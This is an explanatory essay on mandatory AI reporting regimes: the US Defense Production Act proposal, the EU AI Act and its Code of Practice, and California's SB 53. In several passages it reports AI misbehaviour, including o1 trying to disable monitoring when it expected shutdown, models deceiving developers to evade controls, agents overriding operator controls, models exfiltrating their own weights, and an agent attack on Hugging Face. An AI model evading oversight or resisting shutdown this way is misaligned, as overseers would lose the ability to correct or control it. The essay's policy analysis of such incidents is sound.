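# What mandatory AI reporting is for: verification, accountability and market discipline in confidential and published regimes

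## What is reported, to whom, and why

Mandatory AI reporting legally requires companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to disclose information about them to a government body or the public. The main Western examples are an executive order that US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which California enacted in September 2025. President Donald Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, but the two laws still stand.

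Confidential and published regimes differ most in who receives the information. A confidential regime sends it to a government body that faces limits on publishing it, while a published regime requires the developer to make it public. When lawmakers choose between the two, they also decide, sometimes without saying so, what they want the reports for.

### Why developers know more than anyone else

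The models in question are foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. The developer knows what went into the training, runs the tests, and may have its own staff use the model internally well before any release. A customer gets an interface and whatever documents the developer chose to publish. A government gets much the same, unless it has the power to ask for more.

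Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites the energy industry as a warning because its companies did not fully share their insights into climate change with policymakers or the public. For AI, the report relies on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which 14 major developers scored an average of 34% for openness about training data, 31% for openness about the steps they take to reduce risks, and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. These scores are now two years old and measure only disclosure. A company could score badly and still test its models with great care, but outsiders would have no way to know.

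Without this information, governments mistime regulation. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models at all. Buyers need the information too, because a customer who cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one has little reason to pay extra for the testing, which leaves the careful developer to bear that cost alone.

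Voluntary disclosure narrows the gap somewhat. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety rules voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. If both assumptions hold, disclosure has to be mandatory.

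Even when reporting is mandatory, a developer can only report what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues think developers on their own are "simply inadequate" at fully understanding the risks of a technology this new, and they want outside researchers to test models as well. The agency that receives a report may also lack the staff to make sense of it.

### Four kinds of information

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. People count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which drafted reporting rules under Biden's order, stated in the Federal Register (2024) that the calculation D = A × B + C counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A developer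 that counted it as one would halve its total and might fall below a legal limit.

The BIS proposal is the clearest example of reporting on compute itself. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the agency of any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and of any computing cluster (a set of machines joined by very fast networking) with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. It would also have had to report any it planned for the next six months. A cluster at that limit would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, but real training runs are slower.

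These laws also use compute to decide who must report. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. California calls a foundation model a "frontier model" once its training has taken more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or other major modification. The EU's threshold for a "model with systemic risk", its class of the most capable general-purpose models, is ten times lower, at 10^25.

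Lawmakers like compute thresholds partly because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, but compute is still a proxy for danger. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line, and that any numerical test gives most weight to what people can measure. They describe alternatives based on a developer's size, a model's performance in tests, or its number of users. The EU already uses user numbers to regulate very large online platforms, starting at 45 million monthly users. Thresholds also become outdated. When BIS published its proposal in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its limits, and that the 10^26 threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use.

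Capability and risk assessments describe what a finished model can do and what harm might follow. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a system behave in dangerous or unwanted ways. BIS wanted red-team results on, among other things, whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

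Developers often publish such results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its capabilities, the tests on it and its safeguards. OpenAI's card for o1, a model from 2024, describes a test in which o1 was led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal and that someone was monitoring its actions. In 5% of cases it tried to deactivate the monitoring. Bommasani and colleagues, who cite the figure, doubt that such results show any immediate risk, but treat them as a sign of how hard it may become to evaluate and control models. Readers learn little from the 5% figure without an account of the set-up, so the usefulness of a system card depends heavily on how much of the method it describes.

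Safety practices are what the company does about the risks it finds. A developer usually describes them in a safety framework, its written rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks. Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a framework applies to everything the company builds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which it calls a "frontier AI framework", and to comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it protects unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so a thief who copies them has in effect stolen the model. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which lets readers compare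 it with the old one.

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. California's version covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided this happens outside any test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that discovers such an incident has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

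Researchers disagree about how widely to define an incident. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses, harms that could have happened but did not, because those also show where safeguards fail. Bommasani and colleagues prefer to start with a narrow list and widen it later, since reporting schemes in other fields have sometimes collected so much that the important cases got lost. They also warn about underreporting, because compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as some evidence on adverse vaccine reactions suggests.

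### Recipients and purposes

The law may require reports to go to a security agency, a regulator, the public or some combination of these. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities for government recipients: the ability to keep sensitive material secure, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and the independence to respond impartially. The public cannot keep sensitive material secure, but it has other advantages, mainly its size. Thousands of researchers, journalists and customers may notice what a small office would miss.

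Security agencies mostly want situational awareness, meaning that the government knows who is building what so that it can plan and respond. This knowledge is useful even if the government regulates no one. BIS wanted to know how many US companies were developing large models or had the hardware to do so, in part to judge whether the government should stimulate more development.

Verification means checking whether a report is true and complete. Without it, every other use of a report depends on trusting the developer. Bommasani and colleagues propose a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers describe their technology, since they know it best, and independent parties can test the description.

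A company is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to a recipient who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A regulator with the power to fine is the standard example, but courts, legislators and the press can each do part of this. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm, but they concede that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or redress.

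Market discipline is pressure from customers, investors, lenders or insurers who react to what a company discloses. It works without official action, provided these groups can read the information and care about it. Bommasani and colleagues predict a "race to the top" on safety once companies publish their practices and outsiders verify them, because backsliding would be visible.

A single report can serve several of these purposes. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. A security agency could use that result to prepare for attacks, a regulator could ask what the developer did about it before release, and a bank might decide to buy a different model. They would probably not all read the same document, though, because the full details would also help attackers. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade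 secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The purpose a government announces may reflect the legal power available to it. Biden's order had the broad aim of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but it relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report. That statute lets the president gather information about whether American industry can support the national defence, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to justify every question in those terms. It said it wanted safety tests because the armed forces cannot use unreliable products, and cybersecurity details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It wanted evidence on biological weapons because the defence industry had to prepare for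 adversaries who might use AI to build them. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presents the rule as a way to assess "defense-relevant capabilities". These reasons may have been sincere, but someone who read only the legal justification could easily miss other purposes the drafters had in mind.

California's legislators were freer to choose their purposes and gave more than one. Their findings in SB 53 link transparency to accountability, competition and public trust, which are purposes that suit the documents developers must publish. They justify incident reports, which are confidential, by the government's need for prompt warning so that it can monitor and respond. The purpose of those reports is situational awareness. The US Constitution still constrains the state in a different way, because courts are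 wary of laws that compel speech. As Bommasani and colleagues explain, a disclosure mandate is more likely to survive if it asks for "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. An analysis for the California State Assembly of an earlier version of the bill stressed that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain what they do.

The table compares the three designs. The American row describes the 2024 BIS proposal, which lost its basis when Trump rescinded the order behind it. Congress has since taken up the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish reports on their models, disclose safety incidents and submit to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's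 two sponsors was still reworking the text as of 1 December 2026.

| Design | What developers report | Recipient | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2024 proposal) | Large training runs and computing clusters, security measures, red-team results | Bureau of Industry and Security, a security agency | No |
| European Union (AI Act) | Risk mitigation and other model information, serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities; some information also goes to firms that build on the model | Mostly no; a summary of training data is public |
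| California (SB 53): public documents | Safety framework, transparency report for each new model | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| California (SB 53): state filings | Critical safety incidents, summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | No |

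## Reporting to a security agency: the US Defense Production Act scheme

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made AI reporting compulsory in the United States. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It also covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, even if they trained no models on it themselves.

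A "dual-use" model is one that could serve both ordinary and dangerous purposes. The order defined such a model as having at least tens of billions of weights (also called parameters) and performing well, or being easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. BIS's version of the definition gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from those abilities. This makes sense because a thief who stole the weights could probably remove the safeguards.

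A model developer had to report its training activities and plans, how it protected the training process from attack, who held the model's weights and how they guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests and any action it took in response. A catch-all category covered other information about safety or risks to national security. Cluster owners had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

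Before proposing a rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It later called the survey a pilot. Three days after the survey went out, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was also looking at legislation in Congress. A survey of this kind reaches only companies the agency already knows about, whereas the rule BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have required companies to come forward on their own.

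### How the reports would have worked

The proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", which meant citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. The term "company" included universities and research centres. The proposal did not cover foreign developers with no US presence, however large their models were.

The duty applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations and to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. Training included fine-tuning as well as the initial stage. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, Biden's order had set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

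As BIS set it out in the Federal Register, the process had four steps:

1. By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company emails BIS about any covered activity, including anything it plans for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April covers plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS replies with questions on the topics in the order, and may add others. The company has 30 calendar days to answer.
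3. If BIS finds an answer incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it, and this repeats until the answer is complete. If BIS only wants something clarified, the company has seven days and can ask for more.
4. A company with nothing further to report must confirm this every quarter for seven quarters in a row. It can then stop writing until it has a new activity to report.

A company that reported a single training run on 15 April 2025 would therefore still have been filing with BIS on 15 January 2027. Without the later filings, BIS could not tell whether the company had stopped building large models or had stopped reporting. Companies that had completed the January survey had to report only what had changed since.

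BIS estimated that the scheme would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 companies, its upper estimate, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. BIS described all the companies above its thresholds as "well-resourced".

The proposed section set no penalty of its own, but the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to wilfully refuse a request for information made under it, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of this size, though its executives might take a criminal conviction more seriously.

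A quarterly schedule works better for facts that change slowly, such as who owns which cluster, than for unexpected events. A company that decided on 16 April to start a training run could be almost three months into it before its next notice was due. The proposal also did not separately require companies to report incidents when they happened, so BIS might have learned that a model had escaped its developer's controls only by asking the right question the following quarter.

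### Four reasons from a law on industrial capacity

Because Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, BIS had to tie its questions to the national defence. The Act's definition of that term covers homeland security, energy production and space as well as the armed forces, and the Act treats the international competitiveness of US industry as part of the country's ability to defend itself. It also authorises the president to demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of industrial capacity.

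BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that foundation models could improve all these products. Other countries were working to build such models into their defence systems. American defence companies would therefore need good models to stay competitive, and the government needed to know whether they could get them. BIS gave four reasons for collecting information, each linking a type of question to a decision.

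| Reason | What BIS wanted to know | What it would help the government decide |
|---|---|---|
| Supply to the defence industry | How many US companies are developing these models, plan to, or have the hardware | Whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model |
| Reliability | How developers train models to respond to different inputs, and how they test them | Which models the defence industry can use where an accident could kill |
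| Protection from cyberattack | Developers' security measures, resources and practices | Which models are secure enough for essential products |
| Preparation for hostile use | Red-team results and other evidence of dangerous capabilities | Whether to invest in countermeasures, or in safeguards against theft and misuse |

In most of these decisions the government acts as a customer, an investor or a defender, not as a regulator that tells developers how to build their models. The proposed rule contained no safety or reliability standards, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release called the information vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". The purpose of reporting is better described as situational awareness. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said in the same release that reporting would help officials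 "understand the capabilities and security" of advanced systems.

The legal basis also limited what BIS could ask about. The public would want to know if a model gave patients bad medical advice or discriminated against job applicants, but BIS would have struggled to present either as a problem of defence supply.

### Confidentiality and the use of a worrying report

BIS's existing regulations, at 15 CFR 702.3, make survey answers confidential and protect them under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. That section prohibits publication or disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. A danger to the public would not be enough on its own to permit disclosure, although a president could probably describe most serious dangers as matters of national defence.

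This protection gives developers less reason to write their answers defensively, because they know rivals will never read them. Other parts of the government could still benefit from the answers, since BIS often carries out its industrial surveys at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA. Customers, independent researchers and the press would learn nothing and could not judge whether officials had responded well.

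If a company's answers had shown that its next model could break into well-defended computer networks, BIS could have asked more questions, warned the agencies that defend those networks, or recommended spending on countermeasures. Officials could also, in principle, have used the statute's powers to inspect premises and question people under oath, although the proposal set out no procedure for doing so. The rule itself would not have let BIS delay the model's release or order changes to it.

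The Commerce Department has stronger powers under other laws, and it used one of them in June 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed public access to both. The Center is a progressive think tank and strongly critical of the administration, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also refers to the administration requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

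No federal reporting duty was in force at the time, but Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was unusually capable at hacking. The case can therefore be used to argue for or against mandatory reporting. The government acted without it, but only after the developer had disclosed the capability, and a less open company might have given officials nothing to act on. The case also suggests that a report is much more useful to an agency with the power to intervene, which the 2024 rule would not have provided.

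### Objections and replies

BIS accepted public comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular about some of the proposal's weak points: the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store the information.

Opponents of Biden's order objected, with some justification, that he had stretched a law about industrial production to cover AI safety. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that most of its surveys ask about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending, and that some add "a few non-standard questions". A standing duty to describe future training runs and answer questions about red-team results goes well beyond that. In its defence, BIS could point to the text of the statute, which lets the president require reports that are necessary or appropriate "in his discretion". This reply is convincing for the questions about supply, since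 industrial surveys are meant to count the companies that can make a product. It is weaker for the question of whether a model can copy itself, which is only indirectly connected to defence production. Courts never had to settle the matter, because BIS did not issue a final rule that anyone could challenge.

Security is a more practical worry. BIS would have held details of how every leading developer protects its weights and the locations of the largest clusters, and a foreign intelligence service would want both. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive". The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about Trump's newer arrangements, which also concentrate model details in federal systems. Good security can reduce this risk but not remove it, so the information has to be useful enough to justify keeping it in one place.

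Biden's order defined dangerous models by their capabilities, but BIS's thresholds would have identified them by their compute. BIS replied that it would update the technical conditions as the technology changed. Trump's 2026 order measures hacking ability directly, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers this a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. That seems right for judging how dangerous a model is. But a benchmark can only be run on a model that already exists, so an agency that wants advance notice of who is building what still has a reason to ask about compute.

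Trump objected that the order held back innovation. BIS estimated that the reporting scheme would take companies 5,000 hours a year, a small direct burden for companies that spend heavily on computing. Those who share Trump's view could still worry that reporting would lead to stricter rules later, which the estimate does not cover.

### What happened after January 2025

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. BIS had not finalised its proposed rule by then and does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since, so the proposal is in practice defunct.

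The power to survey AI developers comes from the Defense Production Act, not Biden's order, so a president could order another survey for as long as Congress keeps that part of the Act in force. Companies that answered the 2024 survey also keep their confidentiality protection, because it comes from the same Act.

### What reaches the federal government at the end of 2026

No federal rule now requires developers to tell the government that they are training a powerful model or what their safety tests have found. Some general duties remain. For example, certain organisations must report cybersecurity incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A developer might have to report a break-in under those rules, but not a model's capabilities. Congress is considering bills that would go further. For now, almost everything else the government learns comes through arrangements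 that are voluntary, at least on paper.

Trump set up the most important of these in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for signals intelligence and for protecting sensitive government systems, decides which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

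Like Biden's scheme, this one sends information to security officials in confidence. Unlike Biden's, it also gives them the model itself, so they can run their own tests without having to rely on the developer's account. They get less information in other respects, because the order focuses on hacking and does not ask for regular reports on planned training runs, computing clusters or the protection of weights. Developers can also decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as a possible gap in coverage.

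The public knows little about how the arrangement works. Companies reviewed a draft framework at the White House on 4 August, and Forlini (2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. Two days later Fortune (2026) noted that outsiders, including much of the industry, did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Only a handful of companies had attended the meeting. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders could not tell whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

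Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, it said that it was limiting the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, sees the controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, also calls the result licensing in practice. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that officials influenced one release, but it is only a reasonable inference that the company agreed out of fear. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system without a statute behind it. A request backed by the possibility of export controls is harder to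 challenge, because a company that agrees to it has no order to take to court.

The Commerce Department also tests models under agreements with individual companies. Its testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that three more companies joined in 2026 and that the centre can examine models before and after release. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, points out that the centre has no statutory power to delay or block a model or to publish what it finds.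 Businesses that buy the models do not receive the results.

These agreements can give CAISSI better evidence than a written report, but it may lack the staff and independence to use it. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had lost two directors since April, one within days of his hiring, and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that staff had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. In October,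 Reuters had relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Kolt and colleagues require that a recipient be able to respond impartially, which is hard if the findings pass through the president's staff first.

Incident reports are also mostly voluntary. On 16 October, CAISSI, CISA and an NSA centre published ten recommended practices for developers who train and test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices focus on cases where an agent breaks through the operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. They include telling CAISSI and the NSA about these cases and about near misses, and informing the public where appropriate. Including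 near misses improves on Biden's scheme, which never mentioned them, but developers are free not to report them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the highest profile of these arrangements. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the one-page text commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside auditor and reviews by each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but the wording is weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former US government negotiator of binding national security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt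 the controls. The one thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to discuss standards.

Trump followed the Accord with a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the group to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027 (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

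The companies have since promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report on a White House meeting with the industry in early December. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether companies are keeping to the Accord. The report mentions no duty to send the auditors' findings to a federal agency, so the government may see them only if the companies choose to share them.

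## Reporting to a regulator: the EU AI Act

In the European Union, developers report to an authority that can act on what they submit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The Commission can question a company about its files, test its models, fine it and require it to withdraw a model. Under the 2024 American proposal, BIS could have asked questions but could not have restricted a model.

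The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but did not change these dates. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

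### One model's path to the market

Suppose a Californian company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little to make it a frontier model under California's law but three times the EU's threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the law presumes that any model above the threshold meets this test. The Commission can also give this classification to a model below the threshold, for example because it has many business users or because a panel of independent scientists has alerted the Commission to a risk.

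Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. A company that has budgeted for 3 × 10^25 FLOP already knows it will reach the threshold, so the notice may be due before training starts. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, but the Commission may reject the argument. If the company does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out.

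This report covers much less than the one BIS wanted. It concerns one model at a time, and a firm that owns an enormous computing cluster but trains nothing on it does not have to notify the Commission. The AI Act's geographic scope is wider than that of the BIS rule would have been, because it covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep the model's documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

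Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The company must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must give "downstream" firms, which build products on the model, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

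The AI Office sees the documentation only if it asks, so a company could sell an ordinary general-purpose model for years without any official reading that documentation.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies how many days count as undue delay and what a risk assessment should contain, which the article does not define.

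### The Code of Practice

Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's duties. Companies that don't sign must show this by other means. The part on systemic risk, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments.

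The first is to adopt a safety framework. For each risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. For cyberattacks, a tier might begin where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The company must also describe the safeguards required at each tier. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

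Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment. But each company sets its own risk tiers and judges its own model against them. The AI Office sees the company's reasoning, but its approval isn't required.

The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. After launch, the company must review the framework at least once a year, and the review must cover any times the company broke its own rules. Signatories send the AI Office each new version of the framework, but the Code does not require them to send the review, so an official who wanted to know about the lapses would probably have to ask.

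### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the company makes its case for releasing a particular model. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The AI Office can use these conditions to hold the company to its own argument, for example if the company argues that its model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen and an outside tester later shows that it can.

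As evidence, signatories must also describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and what they did to draw out the model's full abilities. They must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. With a report like this on OpenAI's o1, an official could have learned how often the model tried to disable monitoring and read some of its attempts.

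Besides the model's test scores, the company describes the attackers its security is meant to stop, including groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. It outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. It attaches available reports from independent evaluators, or explains why it used none. It must also tell the AI Office about changes that affect risk more widely, for example if people can no longer easily follow a model's written reasoning.

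Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Code's timetable gives it little chance to base such an evaluation on a Model Report, which is due only by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the company first submits an interim report containing the justification. So the company does not need permission to launch, and customers may start using the model before the AI Office has finished reading the report.

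The company must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification, such as new capabilities, a serious incident or a near miss. If the company plans to release a changed version of the model that undermines the justification, it must finish the update before the release. It must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, except for models that have not changed or that it is about to replace with more capable ones.

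### Incident reports

In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into four deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
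|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report when it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even if it is not certain. It has twice as long to report a death as a stolen model, so the gravest harms do not have the shortest deadlines. One likely reason is that a cyberattack can spread while the company investigates, and authorities need time to warn other possible victims.

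The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities, and notes anything the company does not yet know. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any connected patterns, which can include near misses. A near miss alone does not require an incident report, but it may require the company to update its Model Report.

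The Commission has also published a reporting template. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code contains the same principle. Without this principle, lawyers might advise a company not to report until it was sure it had to.

Developers can still disagree about what counts as serious. The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore claim that a break-in with little lasting damage was not reportable. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the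 duty covered this summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents.

### What stays in the file and what the public sees

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, public and national security, and the conduct of investigations. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential material with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The Code applies Article 78 to everything signatories send the AI Office, including full frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports.

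The public gets a summary of training content, which mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work and contains little about danger. The public also gets a list of models with systemic risk, which Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, subject to trade secrets. A customer could learn from the list that a model is classed as having systemic risk, but not how well its developer manages the risks.

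The third is the only one that deals directly with safety. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

This duty changed while the experts were drafting the Code. The third draft, from March 2025, would have committed signatories to publish information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risks, where this was necessary for assessing and reducing them. The final text keeps the necessity condition but no longer mentions public understanding. It specifies more clearly what companies must publish, since it names the two documents and requires a Model Report summary to describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. It is also narrower,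 because it replaces a more open-ended duty to inform with summaries of those documents. Signatories need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process.

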